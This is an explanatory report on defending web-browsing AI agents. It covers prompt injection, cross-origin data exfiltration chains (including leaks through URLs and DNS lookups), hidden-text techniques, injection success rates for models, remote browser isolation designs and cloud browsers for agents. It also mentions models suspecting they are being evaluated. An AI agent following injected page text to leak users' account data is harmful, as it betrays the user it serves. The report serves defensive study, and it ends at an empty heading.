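# Security controls for web-browsing AI agents: in-page enforcement and remote isolation

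## How an AI agent uses a browser and what can go wrong

A browser agent is an AI system that carries out a user's task on the web by reading pages and issuing clicks, keystrokes and navigations. A user might ask it to book a table, compare insurance quotes or work through a backlog of email, and the agent often works in accounts where the user is already logged in. In products called agentic browsers, the agent is part of the browser. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas ship with an agent, and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is an extension that adds one to Google's browser. Other agents, such as the open-source framework Browser Use, control an ordinary browser from outside through automation software.

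Web pages contain a lot of material that neither the user nor the site's owner wrote, and an agent reads it with the user's access. Security engineers limit the possible damage mainly by enforcing rules where the page runs or by running the page on a separate machine. How much either method helps depends on how the agent works and on the kind of attack.

### The agent's cycle

An agent consists of a large language model and a program around it, called the harness. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a design for restricting browser agents, describes how the two work in a loop. The harness captures the current state of the browser tab and sends it to the model along with the user's task. The model returns an action from a fixed list, such as click, scroll or navigate, with any details the action needs, such as a web address or the number of an element on the page. The harness performs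 the action in the browser and captures the changed page, and the loop repeats until the task is complete.

The capture can take several forms. The most direct is the text of the DOM, the browser's internal tree of page elements, but this text is unwieldy for real pages. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) gives the example of a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)", which took more than 100 lines of nested markup. The accessibility tree, a simplified version of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers, needed two entries for the same field, a heading numbered 38 and a text box numbered 39. To fill in the field, the model only has to return an instruction to type into element 39.

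The third option is to give the model a screenshot, from which it returns the coordinates of the spot to click. This method handles visual layout but has trouble with small targets. In October 2025, Vardanyan, who founded a company that makes a browser agent, watched Atlas spend several minutes on a simple calendar widget. The accessibility tree also has gaps, since many sites leave buttons unlabelled and some applications draw their whole interface as a single image. Vardanyan therefore combines the tree with selective screenshots.

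How an agent captures a page also affects what an attacker can hide. White text on a white background and HTML comments are invisible to a person, but both are in the DOM and can reach a model that reads it. A screenshot leaves out the comments but still includes any text that shows on the page.

Browser actions carry very little meaning on their own. Meng and colleagues point out that the same click command can open an email or delete it, depending on what is at the clicked coordinates. An agent that uses purpose-built tools, with one command for sending mail and another for deleting it, is easier to restrict because a rule can apply to a specific command.

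### Origins, sessions and data that travels between sites

Browsers separate websites by origin, the combination of scheme, host name and port in a web address. A bank and a discussion forum have different origins even when they are open in neighbouring tabs. The same-origin policy stops a script in one origin from reading another origin's data. This helps protect accounts the user is logged in to. When a user logs in, the site usually gives the browser a cookie, a small token that the browser attaches to later requests so that the site recognises the user. Without the same-origin policy, a script on the forum could request the bank's account page with the bank's cookie attached and read the balance.

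Suppose the user asks an agent to summarise a thread on the forum, and a post in the thread contains instructions to look up the user's bank balance and put it in a reply. The agent navigates to the bank. The browser attaches the cookie, as it would for the user, and the harness captures the account page. The balance is now in the model's context, the text the model works from. The agent then returns to the forum and types the balance into the reply box. No forum script has read anything from the bank. The data moved from one origin to the other inside the agent, where the browser's same-origin policy does not apply. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes University of Washington tests in which four of seven agentic browsers were vulnerable to this.

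A single page can mix content from trusted and untrusted parties. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, cites measurements that found third-party content on 92% of pages, with a median of 66 third parties per site among the thousand most popular. The browser tracks which frame and origin a document belongs to, but once the harness has turned the page into one block of text or one image, the model has no reliable way to tell an advertisement from the shop's own checkout button. Iqbal describes an agent that follows instructions from an untrusted party as a confused deputy, a computer security term for a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

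Older defences against injected content do not catch this. Sites strip anything a browser might execute from user submissions, but a sentence in plain English contains nothing executable. Other protections assume that a person is present. Browsers block pop-ups until the user has clicked something, require the user's permission before a site can use the camera, and show the site's name in the address bar so that the user can notice a fake. Iqbal argues that these checks lose their basis when software does the clicking. This seems right, because a click is no longer evidence that a human wanted something if a model chose where to click.

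### Hostile code and hostile text

Two quite different threats follow, and much of the confusion in product literature comes from running them together.

Hostile code in a web page or file can exploit a flaw in the browser, letting an attacker read the user's files or run programs on the machine. This threat existed long before agents, which mostly add to it by opening more pages, less cautiously. Browsers still have such flaws. When OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model on 20 recently disclosed, severe flaws in V8, the component of Chromium browsers that runs JavaScript, the model also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The newer browsers that vendors embed in AI products can be even weaker. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that the company Forever Security found ways past the built-in browsers of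 five AI coding tools.

Prompt injection is hostile text in a page or file that an AI model wrongly treats as an instruction. It attacks the agent's judgement, so it can work even when the browser is fully patched and does everything correctly. OpenAI describes attackers of Atlas as targeting the agent inside the browser, where earlier attackers would have phished a person or exploited a software flaw. Specialists call the attack indirect when the text arrives in material the agent processes, which includes every page a browser agent reads as well as the emails, documents and code repositories listed by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026).

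While a successful exploit gives the attacker control of the computer, a successful injection lets the attacker act through the user's accounts, with requests that look ordinary to the sites receiving them. Meng and colleagues, following the programmer Simon Willison, attribute the danger to the combination of access to sensitive resources, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A browser agent has all three because it can look at pages and click on them.

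The threats can overlap, because text on a page can lead to code execution without any memory-corrupting exploit. In the attack on the coding tool Cursor that Help Net Security reports, a page hid a command for the agent behind a harmless-looking button. The agent asked to run the command, the developer approved with one keypress, and a program started on the developer's computer. This route requires an agent with tools that can act on the computer, which an agent confined to web pages lacks.

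### Four trust zones and four ways to cross them

The security firm Trail of Bits examined several agentic browsers and in January 2026 published a scheme for classifying the failures it found. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides the system into four trust zones. The chat context holds the conversation and the agent's working state on the user's side. Third-party servers run the model, so data sent to them leaves the user's control. Browsing origins are the sites the user deals with, each a separate zone with its own private data. The external network is everything else, including attackers' pages and documents.

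Each tool that an agent has moves data between zones. Trail of Bits groups the unwanted movements into four classes of violation:

| Class | Movement of data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the external network into the chat context | The agent fetches a page or opens a PDF that contains an attacker's text |
| CTX_IN ("context in") | From a browsing origin into the chat context, and on to the model's servers | The agent reads a page in the user's logged-in account |
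| REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") | From the chat context into a browsing origin | The agent logs the user in somewhere or adds to the browsing history |
| CTX_OUT ("context out") | From the chat context to the external network | The agent opens a web address that contains information from the chat |

INJECTION alone lets an attacker plant false statements in a summary that the user trusts. INJECTION with REV_CTX_IN can also sign the user in to the attacker's account. Trail of Bits demonstrated this with a page that made the agent open a login link for such an account. The user was signed in silently and might then have entered private information there. INJECTION with CTX_OUT leaks the conversation, which may or may not be sensitive.

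A serious data leak combines three classes. The user asks for a summary of a page that contains an attacker's instructions (INJECTION). The agent follows them and opens a second site where the user has an account. The browser sends the user's cookie, and a private detail from that account enters the chat (CTX_IN). The agent then puts the detail in a web address and opens it, and the attacker reads the detail from the request log (CTX_OUT). Trail of Bits compares this to cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a hostile page makes the browser send a request under the user's login. In that attack the attacker usually couldn't see the reply, whereas an agent reads the reply and can pass it on.

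The last step, sending the stolen data out, is hard to block. Where guardrails limited the agent to approved sites, the testers had it request a non-existent subdomain of an approved site, with the stolen data as part of the name. The lookup that turns names into network addresses carried the data out without any response from the site, and anyone watching unencrypted lookups could read it. The testers also combined stolen data with rare search terms, which a website owner can monitor through Google's reporting tools. An attacker can also reach the agent without a website, by sending the user a message on a social network, which the agent reads when the user asks for a summary of the inbox.

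Trail of Bits did not name the products, because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. It also gave no success rates, so its results show that these chains work in real software but not how often. The full leak needs an injection, a private page and a way to send data out, so a defence can stop it by removing any one of them. The firm also warns that many agentic browsers run on versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security patches, so an injection could steer the agent to a page that exploits a known flaw.

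### How far training the model helps

Developers try to stop the attack at its first step by training the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. They run automated attack tools against the agent, collect the injections that work and train the model on them. Training on more attacks does not necessarily make a better defence. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a study in which researchers from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH ran two published attack tools against the same small model. One tool succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks; the other succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies with methods neither had seen. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse in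 three of the four set-ups. At worst, it failed in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11.

The team explains that the tools find one trick and reword it thousands of times. The team then rewarded the attack tool for finding new techniques and trained the agent to check each action against the user's request. After that, ready-made attacks on a public test bed succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks. Simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected model on those tasks, so 10% is a stress-test figure and not an estimate for ordinary use. Still, the gap between the two rates shows that a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how persistent the attacker was.

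The large developers' own figures have improved quickly. In June 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks hijacked Anthropic's browser agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, 31% of the time before additional safeguards engaged. Claude Opus 5 was released in July, and The Decoder reported that no browser attacks succeeded against it in 129 test scenarios, citing Anthropic's system card, the document of test results that a developer publishes with a model. The two figures may come from different set-ups, since the later one is for the model in Anthropic's own software. Anthropic has also tested its browser extension with and without safeguards against an adaptive attacker, which tries and combines many techniques known to work. In a more general injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

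TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the rules, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. Indirect attacks, which arrive through web pages, emails, files and tool responses, succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. These figures are shares of attack attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in everyday use. In October, OpenAI put GPT-6 Sol's robustness to indirect injection at 97.13% (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*), which means 2.87% of attacks succeeded.

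There is no common test for comparing how well AI models resist prompt injection. VentureBeat's June comparison found that Anthropic published injection results for browser use, OpenAI published them only for connectors (links to outside services), and Google published none for its Gemini 3 models. The security vendor PromptArmor reports successful attacks on the Carbon version of Gemini 4 in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long business tasks, and says no other known benchmark has produced any. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in that result, and the benchmark tests business workflows rather than browsing.

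If each of the 129 scenarios counts as one independent trial, a true attack success rate as high as about 2.3% would still produce zero successes one time in twenty. Real attackers also choose their targets and try repeatedly. At a success rate of 2.87% per attempt, 24 independent attempts would give an attacker a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once. The true chance could be much lower, because attempts against one model are not really independent, and a model that resists one wording will often resist the next. Vardanyan considers even a 1% failure rate unacceptable for an agent with full access to banking, email and company systems.

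Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, and its sibling Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The same caution applies to injection tests.

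In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and likened it to scams and social engineering. The later Opus 5 result is the best evidence so far that training and safeguards can make the success rate of these attacks on browser agents very low. But it comes from one developer's tests, and OpenAI's October figure is well above zero, so a user with a bank account open has reason to want a limit that holds even when the model is fooled.

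### The two families of control

In-page enforcement checks rules where the page runs, through a script in the page, an extension or the browser itself. The same-origin policy is the classic example. Browser makers and site owners first built such rules to stop hostile scripts from stealing data or misusing a login on another site. They later added Content Security Policy, which lets a site restrict the scripts its pages may run. Similar rules can block an agent's request, hide part of a page from it or hold its click until the user approves.

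Remote isolation runs web pages in a browser on another machine, so their code never runs on the user's device. Its original purpose was to contain hostile code. If a page exploits the browser, the attacker gains access to a remote, usually disposable machine instead of the user's laptop. Isolation does not stop hostile text from misleading an agent. If the remote browser is logged in to the user's bank account, an agent that follows an injected instruction can still send money, and the bank will receive a valid request.

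## Remote browser isolation: what crosses to the user's machine

Security companies designed remote isolation for people at work, who should barely notice it. When an employee clicks a link in an email, the page runs on a server, and the employee's usual browser shows a copy that responds to scrolling and typing but should contain nothing dangerous. An agent on the employee's computer sees the same copy, so whether a hidden instruction reaches the agent depends on how the service makes the copy. The three common methods are streaming pixels, mirroring the DOM and sending drawing commands.

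### An isolated session step by step

*Web Browser Remoting Across a Network Using Draw Commands* (Sundberg, Koenig and colleagues, 2022), a patent application from the network company Cloudflare, describes how a session runs. The employer configures its computers, or the gateway between its network and the internet, to send web requests to the isolation service. When a request arrives, the service starts a new browser inside a container, a walled-off environment on the server. It also sends the employee's own browser a small client program, which opens an encrypted connection to the remote browser.

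The remote browser fetches the page, runs its scripts, works out the layout and sends a representation of the result to the user's machine, where a client program displays it. The client also forwards clicks, keystrokes and scrolling to the remote browser, which applies them to the real page. When the user closes the browser, the service deletes the container the remote browser ran in, along with any malware inside.

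A service can put all of a user's tabs in one container or give each tab its own. Sharing a container is more convenient, but an exploit on one page then runs in the same container as the user's other open sites.

According to *Isolation policies* in Cloudflare's product documentation, cookies from ordinary browsing do not go to the remote browser, so a user has to log in again to use an account there. The remote browser then holds a working session, and an attacker who takes over that browser may be able to use the session until the container disappears, even if the exploit never reaches the user's laptop.

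### Streamed pixels

Pixel pushing works much like a remote desktop. The server renders the whole page and sends it to the user as images or video. The page's scripts, markup, comments and searchable text stay on the server. Skyhigh Security, which also sells isolation, credits the method with "maximum isolation" in *What Is Remote Browser Isolation and How Does RBI Work*.

Sundberg and colleagues object that an attacker could still manipulate the pixels to send bad data to the user's browser, though they give no example and were arguing for a rival method. The objection has some basis because the user's browser must decode the images or video, and decoders have bugs. But the server encodes them, so a page's author has little control over the exact bytes that arrive unless an exploit has already taken over the remote browser. A rendered picture can itself carry information past the isolation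 to the user's machine, as SC Media's *Mandiant uncovers QR-code-based bypass of browser isolation security* illustrates.

Printing, copy and paste, and in-page search often fail because the local browser holds only a picture of the page, according to Menlo Security's *Considerations on Closing the Browser Security Gap, Part 5* (2026). Cloudflare's *Redefining browser isolation security* adds that text can look fuzzy on some screens and that encoding video continuously takes a lot of server capacity.

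Pixel pushing also uses the most bandwidth. Doubling a screen's width and height in pixels quadruples the number of pixels to send, though compression absorbs some of the increase. Menlo and Cloudflare both sell alternatives, so they have reason to emphasize its faults, but these faults do follow from the design. Skyhigh Security's *Enterprise Browser vs. Remote Browser Isolation* counters that the lag in newer versions is hard to notice in ordinary office work.

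### A mirrored DOM

Menlo Security sends the structure of the page instead of a picture of it. The remote browser loads the page and runs its scripts, which produces a finished DOM. The service removes active content, such as script elements and the "onclick" attributes that attach code to a button, and sends the rest of the DOM to the user's browser, which displays the page from it. When the remote page changes, the service sends updates.

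The user's browser therefore receives real text, headings, links and form fields. Searching and copying can work as on an ordinary page, and the user's own graphics hardware handles scrolling. The method needs little bandwidth, as even Cloudflare concedes in its comparison of the two older methods.

The security of a mirrored DOM depends on the filter. Cloudflare argues that the method still sends untrusted third-party code to the device, where anything malicious the filter misses can do damage. Cloudflare is a competitor, but independent research supports part of its argument. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* lists HTML parsing and image decoding among the jobs of the renderer, the part of a browser that handles untrusted content. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer (Extended Version)* (2020) also describes the large engineering effort that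 browser makers put into finding flaws in that code. With a mirrored DOM, the user's browser still does some of the renderer's work on material from the hostile page. Removing the scripts helps a great deal, because attackers commonly use JavaScript to set up an exploit.

The filter's location also matters. In the version of DOM mirroring that Sundberg and colleagues criticise, the filter runs on the same remote system as the isolated browser, so an attacker who took over that whole system could send unfiltered markup to the user. A filter on a separate machine would not have this weakness.

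The other complaint is compatibility. Cloudflare says that rebuilt pages can display incorrectly, that a change to a site can break the reconstruction, and that Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace cause particular trouble. Menlo Security says, without citing an outside test, that its version feels the same as ordinary browsing and does not reduce performance.

### Drawing commands

Cloudflare's method sits between the other two. To draw a page, Chromium works out the layout, produces a list of commands, such as drawing a line or a piece of text in a given font, and passes the list to a graphics library called Skia, which turns it into pixels. Cloudflare intercepts the commands just before Skia turns them into pixels, compresses them and sends them to the user. The client program includes a copy of Skia, compiled into a format that any modern browser can run. It carries out the commands on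 a canvas, a blank drawing area in an otherwise almost empty page.

The service sends each font and image once, and later commands refer to it by an identifier. Photographs and video do not reduce well to lines and shapes, so the service passes them through as they are. Sundberg and colleagues also explain that the service can send the commands for a whole layer of the page, including parts below the visible area, so that scrolling feels immediate.

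The page's HTML and scripts do not cross to the user's machine. Some outside evidence for this comes from Campbell (2021), a developer of assistive technology, who complained in *Cloudflare's inaccessible browser contradicts the company's mission* that blind people could not use isolated pages with their screen readers. Screen readers depend on the accessibility tree, which many agents also read, so the complaint suggests that no usable page structure was reaching the user's machine. Cloudflare has since built a screen reader into the remote browser, which speaks the page aloud, according to Cloudflare's *Accessibility*. That helps a blind user but not an agent that needs a numbered list of buttons and fields. The agent would have to work from screenshots and would face the difficulty with small targets that Vardanyan observed in Atlas.

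Cloudflare's *Known limitations* also lists webcams, microphones, Netflix and Spotify as unavailable in its isolation service, and says that sites with 3D graphics may not work. It rules out using the service inside virtual machines, where some agents run.

Drawing commands usually need much less bandwidth than video. Web applications that draw their own interface on a canvas, such as Microsoft Word, were an exception because their content had to be sent as bitmaps. In April 2026, Cloudflare announced in *Canvas Remoting optimizes performance for productivity applications* that its service now sends drawing commands for these applications too. By Cloudflare's own figures, this reduces bandwidth for Word by 90%.

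Cloudflare's claim that the data it sends "is not an attack vector" is too strong. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer (Extended Version)* notes that Skia had four bugs that allowed remote code execution, so attackers can exploit a drawing library. Those bugs were in ordinary browsers, not in Cloudflare's service. Cloudflare's copy of Skia runs inside the local browser's sandbox, which should contain most of the damage, and a web page cannot write the drawing commands directly. An attacker would probably need to take over the remote browser first and then find a second flaw on the user's side.

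### One hostile page, three methods

Suppose a user asks an agent on a laptop to compare prices for garden sheds. One seller's page contains a script that exploits a flaw in V8. The page also contains an instruction for AI agents to enter the buyer's home address and phone number in a form on another site.

With all three methods the script runs on the server, so the exploit compromises the remote browser rather than the laptop. There is little dispute about this. *A Different Approach* (Warudkar, 2026) recommends another kind of product to most companies but accepts that isolation effectively stops browser malware from reaching users' devices. Warudkar works for Skyhigh, which also sells isolation, so this is agreement within the industry, not an independent test.

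What happens to the sentence depends on where the seller put it. The entries below follow from the three designs and assume no extra filtering for hidden text.

| Where the instruction is | Streamed pixels | Mirrored DOM | Drawing commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an HTML comment or attribute | Does not cross | Crosses if the filter removes only active content | Does not cross |
| In an element that the page's styles keep off the screen entirely | Does not cross | Crosses as text | Does not cross |
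| In white text on a white background | Crosses as plain white pixels | Crosses as text | Crosses as a command, but shows as plain white |
| Further down the page | Crosses when the agent scrolls | Crosses as text | Can cross early, and shows when the agent scrolls |
| In ordinary visible text | Crosses | Crosses | Crosses |

Removing scripts does not remove text that a script has already written. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement with 24 injection attempts in one page. In one attempt, a script decoded the instruction after the page had loaded and added it as invisible text. An isolation service would run that script remotely, and the instruction would be ordinary text by the time the service copied the DOM, so a filter that checks for code would not stop it.

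Hidden text is common in real injections. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected servers, and confirmed 15,387 injections. About 70% were in places a browser never displays. More than half were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends ahead of a page. Headers are not part of the DOM or the picture, so none of the three methods would normally pass them on, and a browser agent would rarely read them anyway. Most of these injections seem to target programs that collect web pages in bulk.

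Low contrast was the most common way to hide text within a displayed page, with 2,397 cases. In 1,860 cases, something else covered the text, and only 281 used the standard style settings for making an element invisible. Some injections used several methods at once. Khodayari and colleagues counted any text with a contrast ratio below 4.5, the usual minimum in accessibility guidelines. Text slightly below that ratio is still legible, so the low-contrast figure probably includes text that a model could read in a screenshot.

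Sending pixels or drawing commands would keep many hidden instructions away from an agent on the user's side, although neither method was designed to do so. A mirrored DOM lets more of them through but also preserves the page's structure, which may help the model resist them. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing real injections. Smaller models followed the injections up to 8% of the time when given plain text, but only 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when the input kept structural cues. Most of the injections were crude, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions and return random numbers, so a careful attacker might do considerably better.

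No isolation method removes instructions written in visible text, because the service has to reproduce that text to show the page. Unit 42 found one such instruction in the footer of a site impersonating a betting company, where a human visitor would probably not read it. The shed seller could also put the sentence in a footer, or in the delivery terms. Agents that directly control a remote cloud browser can read the original page instead of the copy.

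### Menlo's "architectural immunity"

Menlo Security markets its product for AI agents with the phrase "Architectural Immunity". The company says its cloud neutralises evasive zero-day threats, which exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker, before they reach a person's device or "an AI reasoning workflow". In March, SiliconANGLE (2026) attributed "Architectural Immunity" to Menlo and described the product as keeping instructions separate from data, so that agents never mistake one for the other.

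The design supports the claim for hostile code, provided the filter works, but the claim is much too strong for hostile text. Menlo Security's more modest technical account, *Menlo Agent Runtime Security (MARS)*, calls prompt injection "an unsolved problem" and describes two defences against it. The service first removes text that people cannot see but models can read, including the white-on-white text mentioned in Menlo Security's *The Next Billion Users Will Not Be Human*. A small AI model then scans the page in chunks for signs of an attack, and the service blocks or cleans any chunk the model flags. If the agent has its own browser, the service does this before sending the page to that browser.

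Removing invisible text is a sensible addition to a mirrored DOM. It would change most entries in the table's middle column, and the counts from Khodayari and colleagues suggest it would catch a large share of the injections now on the web. Neither Khodayari and colleagues nor Unit 42 tested Menlo's product, so their findings support removing hidden text but don't show how well Menlo does it. For visible instructions, the product relies on the scanning model, which can make mistakes like any other detector. "Immunity" is a fair word for part of what isolation does to code, but not for how the product handles text.

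### Controls on what the user does

Isolation forwards clicks and keystrokes unchanged, including harmful ones. Warudkar points out that, unless the employer adds rules, people can still copy or print sensitive material, upload files to an AI tool or type company secrets into a form.

Cloudflare's browser isolation has separate controls for copying, pasting, typing, printing, uploading and downloading. Cloudflare lists "Allow" as the default for each, so a company that turns on isolation without changing these settings places no limits on these actions. An administrator can block copying and pasting completely or allow them only between isolated sites. Parallels offers similar controls for printing, typing, downloading and the clipboard in its isolation product.

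These controls can make an unfamiliar site read-only, so that an employee can look around but cannot type a password or upload a file. *Control input on suspicious sites with Cloudflare Browser Isolation* (Obezuk) proposes this for newly registered domains and for addresses that closely resemble a well-known site's. Read-only access suits sites not yet classified, where blocking would annoy people and full access would be risky.

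The same switches work unevenly on an agent. Clipboard rules are designed for people who copy and paste, but an agent can move a home address from one page to another through the model's context instead of the clipboard. Many companies also isolate only part of their web traffic. Skyhigh Security says that most platforms apply isolation to uncategorised, risky or highly sensitive sessions. The user's email might be open in an ordinary local tab while the shed seller's page runs remotely, and the agent can carry information between them.

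A block on typing is more effective because it would stop the agent from filling in the seller's form. But Cloudflare warns that mouse input still works and that users can enter text through an on-screen keyboard built into the page, which an agent could also click. Blocking the keyboard also does not stop an agent from opening a web address that contains the stolen data, the method Trail of Bits used in its tests. Preventing this requires a rule about which addresses the agent may open.

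On sites where the user has work to do, such as the company's payment system, the administrator has to allow typing. The administrator can set the switches separately for each site and for actions such as typing and printing, but can't use them to allow only the payment the user asked for.

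## Cloud browsers run for agents

A cloud browser runs on a server and is controlled by an AI agent's harness, which sends it commands and receives page content for the model's context. An isolation service for people has to put a copy of the page on the user's screen, but this is unnecessary when an agent is the only user. Many cloud browsers accept the DevTools Protocol, the message interface that outside software uses to inspect and control a Chromium browser.

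Hostile code still runs on the server, but hostile text may reach the agent more easily than it would through streamed pixels. If the harness requests the page's HTML, it also receives comments and white-on-white text that would not be visible in the pixels, unless the service removes them first.

### Inside Kitesurf

In August 2026, Cloudflare announced Kitesurf, a browser built only for agents. It has no tabs, themes or extensions, and it does not use Chromium. Cost was a major reason for this design. Martinho, Constant and colleagues report in *Introducing Kitesurf* that a typical screenshot took 57.8 MiB of memory, compared with 271.0 MiB in Chromium, although Kitesurf took longer. They also designed it on the assumption that every page is untrusted, because an agent visits whatever pages its task requires.

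Kitesurf runs on Workers, Cloudflare's platform for small programs. Workers separates programs with isolates, compartments of memory within the V8 JavaScript engine. Isolates are lighter than containers or virtual machines, but many can share one process, so their separation depends heavily on V8 having no exploitable flaw. Kitesurf divides the browser's work among four components.

When an agent opens the shed seller's page from the earlier example, its command goes to the Engine, the only component that outside software can reach. The Engine supports the DevTools Protocol, so existing automation programs such as Puppeteer and Playwright can drive it. It also stores each session's state. It fetches the page's main document and scripts, but PageScript runs them.

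Every page gets its own PageScript isolate with a clean set of global variables, as do some embedded frames. PageScript parses the HTML, builds the DOM and runs the page's scripts. A hostile script would therefore have to break out of its isolate to reach the agent's other pages. Some scripts generate new code from text as they run, which Workers forbids for security reasons. Kitesurf passes that code to Boa, a second JavaScript engine that runs on top of the first.

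If the agent requests a screenshot, the Engine calls PageRenderer, which takes a description of the finished page from PageScript, paints it and returns an image or PDF. PageRenderer keeps nothing about the page except a disposable cache. The Engine can kill a stuck renderer and start another without losing the session.

The Workers platform makes these three components send every website request through the fourth, SandboxOutbound. SandboxOutbound applies CORS, the rules by which a site lets scripts from other origins read its responses. It also filters responses and returns a "forbidden" error for any request that breaks its policy.

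SandboxOutbound keeps each page's cookies in a separate store. Tabs in an ordinary browser share one cookie store, so an agent misled by a forum post can open the user's bank site and already be logged in. With separate stores, a login on one page should not carry over to another that the agent opens separately.

CORS controls what a page's scripts may read, not where the agent may go, so it does not stop an agent from opening an attacker's URL that contains stolen data. The single network exit would be a good place to enforce a list of permitted sites. Martinho and colleagues call prompt injection a top priority for this kind of browser but describe no component that detects it.

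Kitesurf is also very new. Its first code dates from May 2026, and Cloudflare's engineers relied heavily on AI agents to write it, using a public suite of web standards tests to check the results. The product documentation, Cloudflare's *Kitesurf*, reports 95% coverage for the CORS tests and 83% for the tests of how a browser reads web addresses. A browser works out a page's origin from its address, so errors in reading addresses could undermine rules that depend on the origin, though a failed test is not necessarily a security hole. In Kitesurf's favour, much of the code is in Rust, a language that prevents many of the memory errors behind browser exploits.

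When something goes wrong, Kitesurf shows a blank frame or leaves out an element instead of ending the session. This lets a long task continue, but a model might treat a page with a missing price or warning as complete.

As of November, Kitesurf could not play video, display WebGL graphics or pass bot checks that examine how a browser sets up its encrypted connection. It was also unsuitable for long logged-in sessions that need to keep their state, such as the ten-minute session given as an example in the announcement. This last limit may account for much of Kitesurf's safety in practice, because an agent can't misuse an account without logging in to it.

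A September update added WebMCP, which lets a page offer an agent named tools, according to Cloudflare's *The road to the agentic browser* (2026). For example, a shop could provide an "add to basket" command that the agent uses instead of clicking at coordinates. Such commands are easier to restrict than clicks, but a hostile page could give its tools misleading names or descriptions.

Customers have been able to run their own copies of Kitesurf since November. Zorz (2026) explains in *You can now self-host Kitesurf, Cloudflare's open-source browser for AI agents* that they need a paid Workers plan because Kitesurf relies on a feature called Dynamic Workers to give each page its own isolate. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Open-Sources its Kitesurf Browser Engine for AI Agents* (2026) adds that a deployed copy has no authentication of its own. Unless the owner puts an access check in front of it, a stranger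 who finds the Engine's address could probably use the browser at the owner's expense.

### Hosted Chromium

For tasks that Kitesurf cannot handle, Cloudflare directs customers to the default browser in Browser Run, its automated browsing service. That browser is Chromium running in a container. Browser Run used to share infrastructure with Cloudflare's isolation service for people, but sharing worked badly because people hold long, steady sessions while automated use comes in short bursts.

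Cloudflare's *Browser Run* (2026) describes the move to separate containers, which lets the team upgrade Chrome without coordinating with other products. This matters for security because Trail of Bits found outdated versions of Chromium in many agentic browsers. The move also changed how Cloudflare assigns browsers. The old records of which browsers were free could be 30 seconds out of date, so two requests might try to claim the same one. A database transaction now marks each browser as taken, reserving it for one customer only.

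Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a similar service, AgentCore Browser. According to AWS's *Session management*, each session runs in its own microVM, a small virtual machine with separate processing, memory and files. When the session ends, AWS terminates the machine and clears its memory. A virtual machine is generally a stronger barrier than a container, because containers on one host usually share an operating-system kernel.

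The two services also differ in how long a browser stays open. The Browser Run figures below come from Cloudflare's *Limits*, and the AgentCore figures from AWS's command reference. AWS's earlier preview documentation gave AgentCore a default of 15 minutes.

| | Browser Run (Chromium) | AgentCore Browser |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | A browser in a container, assigned to one customer | A microVM for each session |
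| Default end of session | After 60 seconds without activity | After one hour, even if the agent is busy |
| Longest session | No fixed limit while active; the permitted idle time can be up to 20 minutes | Eight hours |
| Human involvement | A person can watch and take control | A person can watch and take control |

AgentCore's fixed time limit restricts how long an attacker can use a hijacked session. Browser Run has no fixed limit, so an attacker can keep the session open by continuing to send commands, although Cloudflare closes sessions when it releases a new version.

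A cloud browser service that isolates its customers from each other may not isolate the people each customer serves. A travel company, for example, might run agents for thousands of travellers from one Cloudflare account. To save start-up time, Cloudflare suggests reusing browsers and separating tasks with incognito contexts, which have their own cookies and caches. That should keep one traveller's agent from using another's login. But the contexts share a browser, so a serious exploit in one could expose the rest. A company handling logged-in accounts therefore has good reason to start a new browser each time.

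Browserbase, another vendor of hosted browsers, also destroys the virtual machine after each session and uses firewalls to stop a compromised browser from reaching other machines. Its *Your AI browser is one malicious &lt;div&gt; away from going rogue* fairly describes this as containment and acknowledges that attackers will keep finding new prompt injections.

AgentCore can record a session's network traffic and console logs and store them in the customer's Amazon storage, where they can remain after the machine is gone. These recordings help investigators work out what a hijacked agent did. They may also contain private pages the agent opened, so the customer has to protect them as carefully as the accounts those pages came from.

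### Menlo's agent runtime

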